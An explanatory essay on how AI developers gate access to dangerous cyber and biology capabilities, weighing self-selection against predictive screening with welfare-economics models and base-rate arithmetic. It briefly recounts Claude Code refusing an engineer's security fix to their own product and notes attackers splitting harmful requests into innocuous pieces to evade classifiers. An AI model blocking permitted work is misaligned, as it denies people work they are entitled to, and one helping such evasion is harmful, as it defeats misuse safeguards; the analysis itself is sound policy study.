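# Self-selection versus predictive screening for gating access to dangerous AI capabilities

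## How access to dangerous AI capabilities is gated, and the two ways of sorting applicants

Some AI developers now release certain capabilities of their models, mainly in cybersecurity and biology, only to approved users. An access gate is any rule or procedure for deciding who may use a restricted capability. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, introduced access gates for cybersecurity work in the first half of 2026.

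A researcher who publishes the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) ran into one of them that spring while studying a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine. The worm had entered a software package of the password manager Bitwarden, and it searched infected computers for active logins to AI coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. When the researcher asked Claude Code to explain how the worm collected the logins and sent them off, it refused and gave a link to an application form. The researcher described the work, cited published analyses of the worm and submitted the form at noon. Anthropic reviewed who was asking and approved the application at 3:27 that afternoon. Claude Code then answered essentially the same question with a full technical breakdown.

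Many gates have several levels of permission, called access tiers, each with its own entry conditions and set of unblocked capabilities. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the tiers with two requests. The first asks for an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, for a published vulnerability in the web framework React. An ordinary user of GPT-5.5 gets a warning and an invitation to apply to Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's vetting programme, while a vetted user gets the exploit with documentation. The second request is to run that exploit against a live server. GPT-5.5 refuses this even for a vetted user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that OpenAI released to a smaller group of defenders, does it. OpenAI trained this version mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI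 now calls the programme Daybreak Access and its tiers Blue and Red.

### Why developers ask who is using the model

Security knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to repair the code or a thief looking for a way in. Biology has the same problem. Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) uses the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. This is a routine question in immunology, but it is also one step towards altering a virus to escape the immune system. Wybitul places such requests in a grey zone, where the harm depends on who is asking and why.

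Many requests are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. In July 2026 Anthropic distinguished work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, from work with real defensive uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability to test it. Applicants could get access only for the second kind. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's general models block most cybersecurity work for users without approval. Anthropic accepts that this also blocks some harmless programming.

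A developer could try to infer a user's purpose from the conversation instead of checking who the user is. Models already do this to some extent, as do classifiers, which are automated systems that label a request or a user as allowed or blocked. Wybitul objects that all of this context comes from the user, who can lie. An attacker can also split one plainly harmful request into mundane questions that each look safe. Wybitul would therefore refuse grey-zone requests by default and answer them only for people who prove something about themselves, such as that they hold a biosafety certificate.

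Wybitul argues that the scheme cannot leave legitimate users worse off if the developer asks for proof only where it would otherwise refuse, since they can still accept the refusal instead of providing proof. The argument fails when a developer gates a previously open capability, because honest users must then provide proof to keep access they already had. Wybitul concedes this but replies that the burden can be small. He estimates that a gate on every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. That figure is an average over all users, though, and the burden would fall mostly on people who work with pathogens.

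Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) offers a different reason to look at the person. Doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know where to put explosives, but very few use that knowledge to do harm. It argues that their long training teaches them a moral code along with the skill, and that AI now provides the ability without the training. On this view, a developer who asks for professional standing is trying to restore a filter that years of study used to provide. But murderous doctors may be rare because few people in any occupation want to commit murder.

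Gating access is one of several defences against misuse, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Their plan for Google DeepMind combines training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring their use, and restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted groups and purposes. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that OpenAI was shifting away from limiting what models do and towards checking who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

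### Counting the two errors

A gate makes an error when it keeps out a legitimate user (wrongful exclusion) or lets in a malicious one (wrongful admission). Public economists call these exclusion error and inclusion error. Suppose 100 people apply for access, 90 of them legitimate and 10 malicious. These figures are invented, and the malicious share is probably far too high, but it keeps the arithmetic in whole numbers.

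| | Admitted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate applicants | 72 | 18 (wrongful exclusions) | 90 |
| Malicious applicants | 2 (wrongful admissions) | 8 | 10 |
| All applicants | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The table's rows show that the gate wrongly excludes 18 of 90 legitimate applicants and wrongly admits 2 of 10 malicious ones, an error rate of 20% for each group. The columns show that only 2 of the 74 people admitted, under 3%, are malicious, while 18 of the 26 people turned away, or 69%, are legitimate. An advocate of the gate and a critic could each quote a true figure, so it matters which denominator a claim about accuracy uses. The column percentages also depend partly on the base rate, the share of malicious users among all applicants before any screening, which is 10% here.

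With a given method of sorting, a developer can usually reduce wrongful refusals only by accepting more wrongful admissions, and vice versa. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that defenders faced high refusal rates as developers tried to keep the same abilities from malicious hackers. OpenAI does not expect to eliminate wrongful admissions either, and its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, states that the checks will not prevent all misuse.

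The table also leaves out people who never applied. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes Claude Code stopping partway through a security fix to the engineer's own product. The engineer read the conditions for an exemption and objected to the wait, the data retention and the identity document requirement. People who decide not to apply for such reasons don't appear in the developer's records. If there had been 30 more legitimate users like this in the example above, the gate would have kept out 48 of 120, or 40%.

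Targeting efficiency is how well a procedure reaches the intended people and no others for a given amount of resources, including the time of both applicants and reviewers. If a ten-minute check and a month of interviews both produced the table above, the ten-minute check would have the higher targeting efficiency.

### Prediction and self-selection

Predictive screening uses people's observable traits or behaviour to estimate how likely they are to cause harm, and admits or refuses them accordingly. According to the October 2026 help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic considers an organisation's main business and the legal environment it operates in, and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic treats these traits as signs that someone might divert the capability or pass it on. Screening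 can also use behaviour. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) compares Anthropic's blocks to the way banks establish a customer's normal activity so that unusual activity stands out.

Self-selection sorts applicants by letting them decide whether access is worth the conditions attached. The developer sets conditions that it hopes legitimate users will tolerate and malicious users will not, so it does not have to guess who is dangerous. For example, recording every session may strongly discourage a thief but barely bother an honest tester. The engineer's complaint shows how this can go wrong, since the people most annoyed by a condition may be honest.

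How much a gate protects also depends on how far the restricted model exceeds what a malicious user can get elsewhere. techtipsy argues that criminals don't need anyone's approval because they can use an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, with its safeguards removed. If such models were as good as the restricted ones, a gate would inconvenience defenders without stopping criminals. OpenAI expected capable open-weight models to spread soon and concluded that defenders should get the strongest tools first.

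### Price, ordeal, verification and credential

People often run together four kinds of entry condition that sort applicants in different ways. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has an example of each.

A price is a payment of money. Anthropic's programme is open only to paying customers, which screens out people who cannot or will not pay, but not a well-funded criminal gang. An ordeal is a burden other than money, such as time, travel or paperwork, that applicants must bear and that produces no useful information by itself. The closest thing to an ordeal in Anthropic's programme is the wait for a decision, which has a target of two days at the lowest tier, although the wait is a by-product of the review and is not meant to deter applicants. The application form is partly an ordeal because it takes effort to fill in, but the answers also give Anthropic information.

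Verification means checking an applicant's claim, such as their identity, employer or authorisation, against independent evidence. Individuals who apply to Anthropic's programme need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. These checks confirm the applicant's name but not their intentions. Wybitul puts the cost of commercial identity checks at under $2 a user and expects them to help mainly by leaving an audit trail and deterring people. A person planning a crime has more to lose by giving their name, so an identity check can work through self-selection even when the developer makes no prediction from the name.

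A credential is a proof of standing issued by someone other than the applicant, such as a certificate or registry entry. For its offensive-testing tier, Anthropic accepts evidence including the OSCP (a penetration-testing certificate) and accreditation by the industry body CREST. A credential lets the developer rely on someone else's judgement, usually about competence. The developer still has to verify the credential, and Anthropic warns applicants that a screenshot is usually not enough. Credentials also exclude people for reasons unrelated to risk. Wybitul points out that researchers in some countries cannot obtain the certificates a developer might ask for.

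One requirement can belong to several of these kinds at once. OpenAI asks individual applicants for a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. The key costs money, takes some effort to set up, and protects an approved account from thieves. If misuse fell after a developer introduced such a requirement, the drop alone would not show whether the expense, the effort or the better security had caused it.

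### The parallel with welfare targeting

Public economics is a good source of evidence because welfare officials also have to select people by a trait they cannot see. Where most people work without payslips or tax records, officials cannot directly tell which households are poor. Some governments use predictive screening, such as a proxy means test, which is a formula that estimates a household's poverty from visible assets like a motorbike or the material of the roof. Others use self-selection, asking people to apply and leaving each household to decide whether the benefit is worth the trip and the forms. Economists have tested both methods, in some cases by randomly assigning villages to one or the other.

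They can also check the results. A survey team can visit households that did and did not get the benefit, measure what they consume, and fill in all four cells of a table like the one above. An AI developer mostly sees the bottom row, because a malicious user who avoids detection looks like a legitimate one, and the developer never learns what a refused applicant would have done with access.

Welfare programmes and access gates differ mainly in who is harmed by a mistake. If a welfare office wrongly refuses a poor household, that household loses a benefit, and if it wrongly admits a better-off one, the mistake costs the programme roughly the value of the benefit. A malicious user who gets through an access gate may harm third parties, and the damage can exceed the value of the access. Wrongly refusing a user can also harm third parties. For example, a hospital's patients are worse off if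 its security team cannot find the flaws in its systems, but that harm depends on the team having no other tool and on someone attacking the hospital.

The weight given to each kind of error can change which of two gates is better. The gate in the table makes 18 wrongful exclusions and 2 wrongful admissions, and a stricter one might make 45 and 1. If every error counts the same, the looser gate is better, with 20 errors against 46. If one wrongful admission does as much harm as 100 wrongful exclusions, the weighted totals are 218 for the looser gate and 145 for the stricter one, so the stricter gate is better. The two gates tie if one wrongful admission does as much harm as 27 wrongful exclusions. Welfare research can help estimate how many people of each kind a procedure lets through, but the weight has to come from evidence about the harm misuse does.

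## Theory: when a costly application step deters the right people

The number of errors a gate makes depends partly on who applies, and a developer can change who applies by making the application more burdensome. Economists worked out the theory of such burdens for welfare programmes. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) argued in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* that a government can sometimes do more for poor people by making its benefits less pleasant to claim.

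### Why a wasteful cost can help

The government in their model wants to give money to the people who need it most, but it cannot observe need, only indicators such as earnings, which a better-off person can imitate. In their numerical example, two people have the same tastes but one can earn twice as much per hour as the other. The government taxes the high earner and pays a transfer to anyone with a low enough income. If the transfer is too generous, the high earner will cut back on work and claim it too, which limits how much the government can pay.

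The government can loosen that limit by capping recipients' earnings slightly below what they would choose. Working a bit less barely hurts someone who already works the amount they like best, but the lower cap hurts an impostor much more, because an impostor would prefer to earn far more. In the example, the government caps the poorer person's earnings at 3.6 units instead of the 4.2 they would have chosen, and can then raise the transfer from 1.25 to 1.575 without attracting the impostor. The poorer person ends up better off despite the cap, but the two people's total utility rises only slightly, from 7.237 with an ordinary transfer to 7.248 with the cap, compared with 7.131 with no transfer.

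An ordeal is the extreme case because the burden it puts on applicants benefits no one. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two people who would gain 100 and 10 units of utility from a benefit. If the trouble of claiming reduces each person's gain by 11 units, only the first person claims, and is left with 89. That is 21 units less than if both people received the benefit freely, so the ordeal only makes sense if the government has a better use for the benefit it saves. If it can give that benefit to another person who would gain 100, the two benefits produce 178 units with the ordeal, compared with 110 without it.

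Ordeals sort applicants better when they are less of a burden to those who benefit more. Nichols and Zeckhauser's example is a rule that Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, would cover certain care only in hospital. Very sick patients mostly want to be in hospital anyway, while people with minor complaints do not. The rule also applied to a girl with viral encephalitis who preferred to be at home, until President Reagan had it waived for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser concluded that restrictions must burden impostors substantially more than intended recipients, and that any workable set of restrictions will still admit some impostors and exclude some intended recipients.

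Besley and Coate (1992), in *Workfare versus Welfare*, worked out when one kind of ordeal, a requirement to work for benefits, saves the government money. In their model, the government wants to bring everyone up to a poverty line as cheaply as possible but cannot see what people earn. An hour of required work costs people what they could have earned in that hour, so it costs better-off people more. But poor claimants also lose earnings, which the government has to replace. Economists later ran a randomised experiment in Indonesia to test whether ordeals deter better-off people more.

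Suppose poor people earn $2 an hour and are $30 a week short of the poverty line, while everyone else earns $5 an hour. The government could pay everyone $30, or it could require ten hours of work and pay $50, of which $20 replaces the poor person's lost earnings. Someone who earns $5 an hour would give up $50 to receive $50, so has no reason to claim. For 100 people, paying everyone costs $3,000. The work requirement costs $2,000 if 40 of them are poor, but $3,500 if 70 are. Besley and Coate's general condition is that the work requirement is cheaper if the poor's wage is below the other group's wage multiplied by the other group's share of the population.

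So a work requirement is most useful when the intended recipients are a small part of the population. But nearly all potential applicants at an access gate are presumably legitimate. An ordeal would therefore waste many people's time to deter a few, and only the scale of the harm those few might do could justify it.

Besley and Coate also found that the government needs a work requirement less if it can observe earnings, because an impostor then has to earn less to look poor. Monitoring could play the same role for an AI developer. If malicious users have to behave like defenders to avoid detection, access is worth less to them, and a lighter application burden may be enough.

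### Who applies when access has a cost

The same reasoning applies to access gates in a simple model. Let *v* be what access is worth to a person, in money, and *c* the cost of meeting the conditions, including time and trouble. The person applies if *v* is greater than *c*. Assume for now that everyone who meets the conditions gets in.

Now suppose the developer raises *c* by one dollar. Some legitimate users drop out, but they lose almost nothing themselves, because access was barely worth the trouble to them. Every legitimate user who still applies loses a dollar. Some malicious users may drop out too, and the harm they would have done does not happen. If legitimate work benefits only the person doing it, the increase is worthwhile when

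*m* × *H* > *L* × $1

where *m* is the number of malicious users who drop out because of the extra dollar, *H* is the average harm each would have done, and *L* is the number of legitimate users who still apply. The harm can be enormous, but if *m* is zero the increase is still a pure loss.

In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, the person who should get the benefit values it most and is the last to give up. Misuse may reverse that order. A thief who hopes to empty a company's accounts could value an exploit-writing model far more than a student who wants to finish a course exercise would. An application step that is equally burdensome for everyone would then deter the student first.

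Suppose 1,000 legitimate users value access at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $1,000, and 10 malicious users each value it at $5,000. An ordeal that costs each applicant $100 excludes 10% of the legitimate users and none of the malicious ones. If the developer keeps raising the cost, the last legitimate user stops applying at $1,000, while the malicious users keep applying until it reaches $5,000. Requiring a credential that legitimate users can document for $50, but that malicious users would have to spend $10,000 to fake, excludes 5% of the legitimate users and all of the malicious ones.

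| Condition for access | Legitimate users excluded (of 1,000) | Malicious users excluded (of 10) | Net value to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | $500,000 |
| $100 ordeal | 100 | 0 | $405,000 |
| $5,001 ordeal | 1,000 | 10 | $0 |
| Credential costing $50, or $10,000 to fake | 50 | 10 | $451,250 |

The last column is what access is worth to the legitimate users who apply, minus what they spend on applying. The $100 ordeal costs legitimate users $95,000. The 900 who still apply spend $90,000 of this, and the 100 who drop out lose the other $5,000. Counting only the wrongful exclusions would miss most of this cost.

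### Cost level and cost gap

In this example, the requirement sorts applicants through the cost gap, the difference between what it costs a malicious applicant and what it costs a genuine one. Raising the cost equally for everyone doesn't improve the sorting. If the developer added a $100 form to the credential, it would lose another 10% of legitimate users and deter no more malicious ones. The developer could also choose a cheaper credential. If faking always costs 200 times as much as the real thing, a credential that costs $26 to document would cost $5,200 to fake, which would still stop every malicious user and would exclude only 2.6% of legitimate ones. A developer who doesn't know exactly how much malicious users value access might reasonably want a wider margin than that.

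A large gap in cost between legitimate and malicious users is still not enough if faking remains worthwhile. A credential that costs $50 to document and $4,000 to fake would stop none of the malicious users here, because they value access at $5,000.

In Tokarski's (2025) *Screening with Tolls and Damages*, a person's choice depends on how much they value the good divided by how burdensome they find each unit of the cost. Someone who values access at $1,000 but finds paperwork twice as burdensome as usual will behave like an ordinary applicant who values it at $500. So if a malicious user values access ten times as much as a legitimate one, the malicious user will give up first only if they find the requirement more than ten times as burdensome. Waiting or filling in forms seems unlikely to create so large a difference. Proof of employment at a hospital might, because an employee can ask for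 a letter while an outsider has to forge one and arrange for somebody to confirm it.

A costly application step raises criminals' costs only by the price of their cheapest way to get access. If they can buy an approved account for $500, requiring a certificate that would cost $10,000 to forge adds only $500 to their costs. This is a good reason to secure approved accounts as well as check applicants.

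AI may also shrink the gap by making false applications easier to write. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) start from Michael Spence's theory of signalling, in which an action reveals something about people only because it is harder for some of them than for others. They model an employer who sees applicants' qualifications and work history but has to infer other qualities from materials such as cover letters. Some applicants can exaggerate much more easily than others for reasons unrelated to the job, so a strong letter could come from a good candidate or from somebody who is good at writing letters. Qian and Yu prove that as these differences grow, the best hiring rule, counting the burden on applicants as well as the employer's gain, comes ever closer to selecting on qualifications and work history alone.

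A developer that asks applicants to describe their security research has a similar problem. When letters still carry some information, Qian and Yu propose admitting people with strong records directly and offering some of the others an optional written route. Such a gate would admit an established security firm on its record and let an unknown researcher make a case in writing. But their result assumes that, among applicants with equal records, skill at exaggerating is unrelated to the hidden quality the employer wants. People who intend fraud may well be better at exaggerating than honest applicants, in which case a persuasive description could even count against the applicant.

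### Opportunists, open-weight models and volunteer maintainers

The worked example assumes that every malicious user values access highly, but some may be bored or curious and unwilling to spend an evening on a form. Suppose eight of the ten malicious users value access at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $200, and the other two value it at $5,000. The $100 ordeal now deters four of the ten. It still costs legitimate users $95,000, so it is worthwhile if those four would have done an average of more than $23,750 of harm each.

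A serious break-in would easily meet that threshold, but an opportunist who may never succeed at anything perhaps would not. The two determined users still have access. If they would have done most of the damage, the 40% reduction in malicious users would greatly overstate how much harm the ordeal prevents. Opportunists are more of a concern if, as Schneier on Security argues, AI gives people ability without years of training.

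The value of access is its advantage over the next best option. Suppose an open-weight model can do 90% of what the restricted model does, for everyone. Legitimate users' values then run from $0 to $100, and malicious users' values fall to $500. The $100 ordeal now excludes every legitimate user and still no malicious ones, and the $50 credential excludes half the legitimate users. The developer should therefore lighten its requirements as the alternatives improve. A faking cost just above $500 is now enough to deter the malicious users. The developer also gains less from deterring them, because they can switch to the open-weight model and may do most of the same harm with it.

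Open-weight models may also suit criminals better than defenders, because defenders such as a bank's security staff may have to use approved suppliers. The restricted model might then offer criminals almost no extra benefit, so even a trivial ordeal would deter them from applying. The developer would see hardly any malicious applicants while attacks continued with other tools. A low rate of wrongful admission is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a gate prevents harm.

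The model also assumed that legitimate users keep all the benefit of their work. This is a poor description of the volunteers who maintain open-source software, code that anyone can use and that many companies build into their products. Say access is worth $40 to a maintainer who would use it to find flaws in a library, and $20,000 to the companies that depend on the library. The $50 credential would put the maintainer off. To allow for this, the condition for raising the cost by a dollar becomes

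*m* × *H* > *L* × $1 + *d* × *B*

where *d* is the number of legitimate users who drop out because of the extra dollar, and *B* is the average benefit their work would have brought to others. If *B* is $2,000 throughout the worked example, the total cost of the $100 ordeal rises from $95,000 to $295,000, and the cost of the credential rises from $48,750 to $148,750.

Besley and Coate describe a similar failure in welfare programs. If people are poor because they especially dislike work, rather than because their wages are low, a work requirement deters the people it was meant to reach. It also shuts out people who cannot work, unless officials can identify and exempt them.

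An AI developer could accept proof that maintainers already have: a public record of several years of accepted code changes. Maintainers can show this record in minutes, but building one takes years. An identity check may be a much bigger obstacle for a maintainer who works under a pseudonym, even if it takes no longer to complete.

### Adding an ordeal to prices

Developers can also charge money, and a price may serve the same purpose as an ordeal without wasting anyone's time. In *Screening Frontiers*, Yang (2026) asks when an ordeal is still worth using if a government can already tax income as it likes. The model's government weights the welfare of less able people at least as heavily as that of more able people, and it has to allow for more able people working less to reduce their tax.

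Yang finds that the ordeal must burden more able people more than less able people, and must also raise what Yang calls the take-up elasticity, which is how much the number of people in work responds to a small proportional tax cut. The comparison with and without the ordeal starts from the same number of workers. If the ordeal does not make that response larger, taxes alone do at least as well under Yang's assumptions.

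An ordeal satisfies the elasticity condition by taking a larger share of able people's gain than of other people's. This makes people's gains more alike, so the government can leave able people with less and still keep them from posing as less able. Without that effect, nothing makes up for the value the ordeal destroys. In Yang's example, an ordeal shrinks everybody's gain by some percentage. It can help if the percentage is larger for more able people, but is useless if it is smaller.

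When the two conditions are applied loosely to misuse, a check can meet one and fail the other. Suppose a check costs a legitimate user $100 and a malicious user $500. The malicious user bears the higher cost, but if the legitimate user values access at $500 and the malicious user values it at $5,000, the check takes a fifth of the legitimate user's gain and only a tenth of the malicious user's. The credential in the worked example does far better because it takes a tenth of the same legitimate user's gain and costs the malicious user twice what access is worth to them. Yang's model doesn't include harm to third parties, so the conditions are a useful guide here but not a proof.

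According to Qian and Yu, Yang, Piotr Dworczak and Mohammad Akbarpour (2025) ranked screening devices by how well they target and how much benefit they leave to the people who get through. Yang adds that the desirable elasticity is reversed when people receive cash for completing an ordeal. A larger payment should then attract few extra people, because the burden of a good ordeal rises steeply with ability. An access gate looks more like this case, since access is the reward for completing the application. It would therefore be useful to check whether a gate attracts many more impostors when the model behind it becomes more capable.

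*Costly Multidimensional Screening* (Yang, 2022), an earlier paper by the same economist, shows that a seller who can charge money should not add an ordeal if the people who value the product most also tend to find the ordeal easiest. The paper takes up economist Joseph Stiglitz's story about an insurer on the fifth floor of a building with no lift. People in poor health want insurance most but struggle with the stairs, so the climb can help the insurer tell customers apart. But if people in poor health are more often out of work, they lose less by waiting, so a queue could make it easier for them to pass as healthy. Shepard and Wagner later found that a small enrolment hurdle in health insurance mostly kept out healthier people.

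Yang's theorem doesn't rule out ordeals in access gates, even if malicious applicants have both more to gain and more time to spare. The proof assumes that if serving a customer who values the product less creates a net benefit, so does serving one who values it more. Misuse breaks this assumption, because access worth $5,000 to a malicious user may cause $1 million of damage. But a requirement that malicious applicants find easier than honest ones do still deters honest applicants more.

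### Restricting what users get

A developer can also make the product itself less useful, through delays, limits on use or lower quality. Tokarski calls these restrictions "damages" and contrasts them with "tolls", such as fees, queues and paperwork, which leave the product intact. When people differ only in how much they value one scarce good, everyone always does at least as well under tolls as under damages.

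Suppose there is only enough of a good for the people who value it at $500 or more, and everyone has an alternative worth $200. Either a $300 toll or a cut in the good's quality to 40% would make someone who values it at $500 indifferent between the good and the alternative. But the quality cut takes more from people who value the good more, so someone who values it at $1,000 keeps $700 under the toll and only $400 under the quality cut.

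The answer can change when there are two goods. Tokarski shows that damaging one of them can be worthwhile if people who value one highly also tend to value the other highly, as might be true of two access tiers. In one example, the burden needed to limit demand for the more popular good cancels nearly all of that good's advantage for a third of the population. Lowering its quality also limits demand, but leaves a real gain to people who have little use for the other good. *No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects* (2024) finds that variety generally weakens the case for costly screening, because people who pick their favourite from what is available already sort themselves fairly well. Both results are about rationing a fixed supply. A developer with enough computing power can serve one more honest user without turning another away, so the case for gating access has to rest on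 the harm it prevents.

Lowering quality for everyone doesn't change the order in which people leave, even if malicious users value access most and so lose the most. At 40% quality, access in the worked example is still worth $2,000 to a malicious user and at most $400 to a legitimate one. To change that order, a restriction has to remove something that malicious users need and legitimate users can mostly do without. Suppose a restriction leaves legitimate users with 90% of their original value and malicious users with 1%, which is $50. A $60 ordeal then excludes all of the malicious users and about 7% of the legitimate ones. Without the restriction, the same ordeal would exclude 6% of legitimate users and no malicious ones.

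One restriction of this type is OpenAI's rule that GPT-5.5 may write an exploit for a vetted user but not run it against a live server. The rule probably removes much less than 99% of the value to an intruder, who can run the finished exploit without the model's help.

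## Theory: what prediction can do when malicious users are rare

A burdensome application step affects every legitimate applicant in order to keep out a few malicious ones. A developer can avoid this by using traits it can already observe to decide who gets access. The economist George Akerlof named this approach tagging in a 1978 paper, later reprinted as *The economics of “tagging” as applied to the optimal income tax* (2009). A government that uses tags identifies groups that are needy on average, using traits such as age or employment status, and gives everyone in those groups better terms than other people.

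Tagging allows generous payments with low tax rates. Suppose average income is $50,000 and a government pays everyone $10,000, funded by a flat tax on income. The payments alone require a tax rate of 20%. If it pays only a tagged group of a tenth of the population, a rate of 2% is enough. But poor people outside the group get nothing, and well-off people inside it get money they don't need.

An AI developer could tag by employer, for example by admitting everyone on a hospital's security team without individual applications. This would also admit a team member who intends harm, and it does nothing for a skilled researcher who works alone. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) compared rules that treat a whole group alike with rules that predict each person's need. Group rules were more efficient when data were expensive, individuals were hard to predict and groups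 differed a lot from one another. The first two conditions probably hold for misuse, but the third is doubtful because malicious users may be thinly spread across many kinds of employer and country.

Some tags are also unpopular even when they are informative. The economist Matthew Weinzierl points out that US tax policy gives special treatment for blindness but not for gender, race or height. He argues that this is because people care about equal sacrifice as well as total welfare. People could object in a similar way to a gate that sorted applicants by nationality, however well nationality predicted misuse.

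### Most flagged applicants are legitimate

Predictive screening usually combines many traits into a score for each person. Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and 50 are malicious, a base rate of 0.05%. The developer's predictor flags 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones. It therefore flags 45 malicious people and about 4,998 legitimate ones, so under 1% of the people it flags are malicious.

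Bayes' rule gives the same answer. It multiplies the odds that an applicant is malicious by how much more often the predictor flags malicious people than legitimate ones:

(50 ÷ 99,950) × (90% ÷ 5%) ≈ 1 ÷ 111

A flag raises the odds that a user is malicious 18-fold, but only from about 1:2,000 to about 1:110. *How to Not Catch Terrorists* (Schneier, 2007) makes the same argument against searching personal data for signs of terrorism. In one of its examples, the police would have to investigate 270,000 potential plots a day to find one real plot a month, or about eight million leads for each real plot.

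The developer can change these numbers by moving the threshold, the score above which the predictor flags someone. The table below assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the curves are far enough apart to give the 90% and 5% rates above.

| Malicious applicants flagged (of 50) | Legitimate applicants flagged (of 99,950) | Malicious share of those flagged | Extra legitimate applicants flagged per extra malicious one |
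|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 55% | 0.8 |
| 25 | 171 | 13% | 11 |
| 35 | 815 | 4% | 64 |
| 45 | 4,998 | 0.9% | 418 |
| 49 | 19,100 | 0.3% | 3,500 |

At the strictest threshold, most flags are correct, but the gate lets in 40 of the 50 malicious applicants. The last column is the most useful for choosing a threshold because it compares each row with the row above. If one wrongful admission does as much harm as 100 wrongful exclusions, the developer should flag 64 more legitimate people to catch another malicious one, but not 418. If it does as much harm as 2,000, the developer should go as far as the fourth row. The figures in the top rows depend heavily on the bell-curve assumption because they describe the few legitimate people with the most extreme scores.

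So a predictor can be worth using even if nearly everyone it flags is legitimate. Refusing all those flagged in the fourth row is better than admitting everyone if one wrongful admission does more harm than 111 wrongful exclusions. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, which repeats Schneier's argument, also warns against concluding that nobody should screen for rare events.

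The 5% rate is an average, and the errors may fall mostly on certain people. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested systems meant to detect when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One detector scored attacks above non-attacks 88% of the time. When 2% of cases were attacks, with a threshold that caught 80% of them, it still produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases and 39% of harmless cases that were hard to tell from attacks.

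Applicants for restricted cybersecurity tools are likely to resemble the second group, because legitimate penetration testers do much of what attackers do. If the predictor's error rate rose in the same proportion, from 5% to about 16%, it would flag roughly 16,000 legitimate applicants. A developer that measured the error rate on its ordinary customers would therefore underestimate how many applicants it would wrongly exclude.

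### Few known cases and missing outcomes

The calculation also assumes that the developer knows how accurate its predictor is. The Cato Institute's *Data Mining Doesn't Catch Terrorists* argues that terrorism is too rare to provide patterns to learn from. A retailer can study thousands of past customers to find likely new ones, but a security agency has few past attackers to study. This objection is weaker for everyday computer crime, which is common enough to provide many examples, than for attempts to make biological weapons.

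Suppose a developer has 20 confirmed cases of misuse that it did not use to build the predictor, and the predictor flags 18 of them. The estimated detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. These cases may also over-represent careless users, because somebody had to discover them. The error rate for harmless cases can be uncertain too. In a test of a commercial text-safety classifier, *SITO* (2026) found no false flags in three categories of harm, but each category had fewer than 120 harmless English examples, so the true rate could have been as high as 3.2%.

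More experience does not necessarily solve this, because the developer still sees no outcomes for the people it refuses. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of banks that turn down loan applicants.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that repeatedly retraining a model on accepted applicants can make it as wrong as it can be. In its example, 90% of applicants are of one kind and 10% are of another, and all of them would turn out well if accepted. The model can treat both kinds alike or favour the rarer kind by some amount. If it were trained on data about everyone, it would learn to treat them alike. But if it starts by favouring the rarer kind even slightly, it accepts only that kind. Those applicants all do well, and the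 model gets no data on the other 90% to correct it, so retraining makes it favour the rarer kind as strongly as it can.

Valdrighi and colleagues deal with the missing outcomes of refused applicants by setting a plausible range for them and training the model against the worst case in that range. In a lending simulation, this worked almost as well as having everyone's outcomes. The method is more accurate when the range is narrow, but an AI developer has little evidence for narrowing it.

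A lender can also accept a few risky applicants at random to learn whether they repay. A developer that did the same with 50 of the 5,043 people flagged in the example would have a 36% chance of admitting at least one malicious user. Most such trials would therefore produce no new examples of misuse, and any they did produce would come from giving an attacker access. The trials could still show how useful access is to legitimate people whom the predictor flags.

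### Applicants who try to look safe

Malicious applicants can also change the traits a predictor relies on. If half of the 50 learned to look like ordinary applicants, the predictor would flag those 25 only 5% of the time. It would catch about 24 malicious people instead of 45, while still wrongly flagging 4,998 legitimate applicants.

Retraining can keep up with applicants who adapt slowly. Valdrighi and colleagues build on an earlier theorem by Juan Carlos Perdomo and co-authors, which shows that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if

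*ε* × *β* ÷ *γ* < 1

Here *ε* is how much the population changes when the model changes, *β* is how strongly those changes affect training, and *γ* is how sharply the model's error rises as it moves away from the best fit. A model is stable if the developer would not want to change it after seeing how people respond to it, though another model might still do better overall. The theorem also requires knowing the outcome for everyone. Determined attackers have a large *ε* because they will change whatever they need to.

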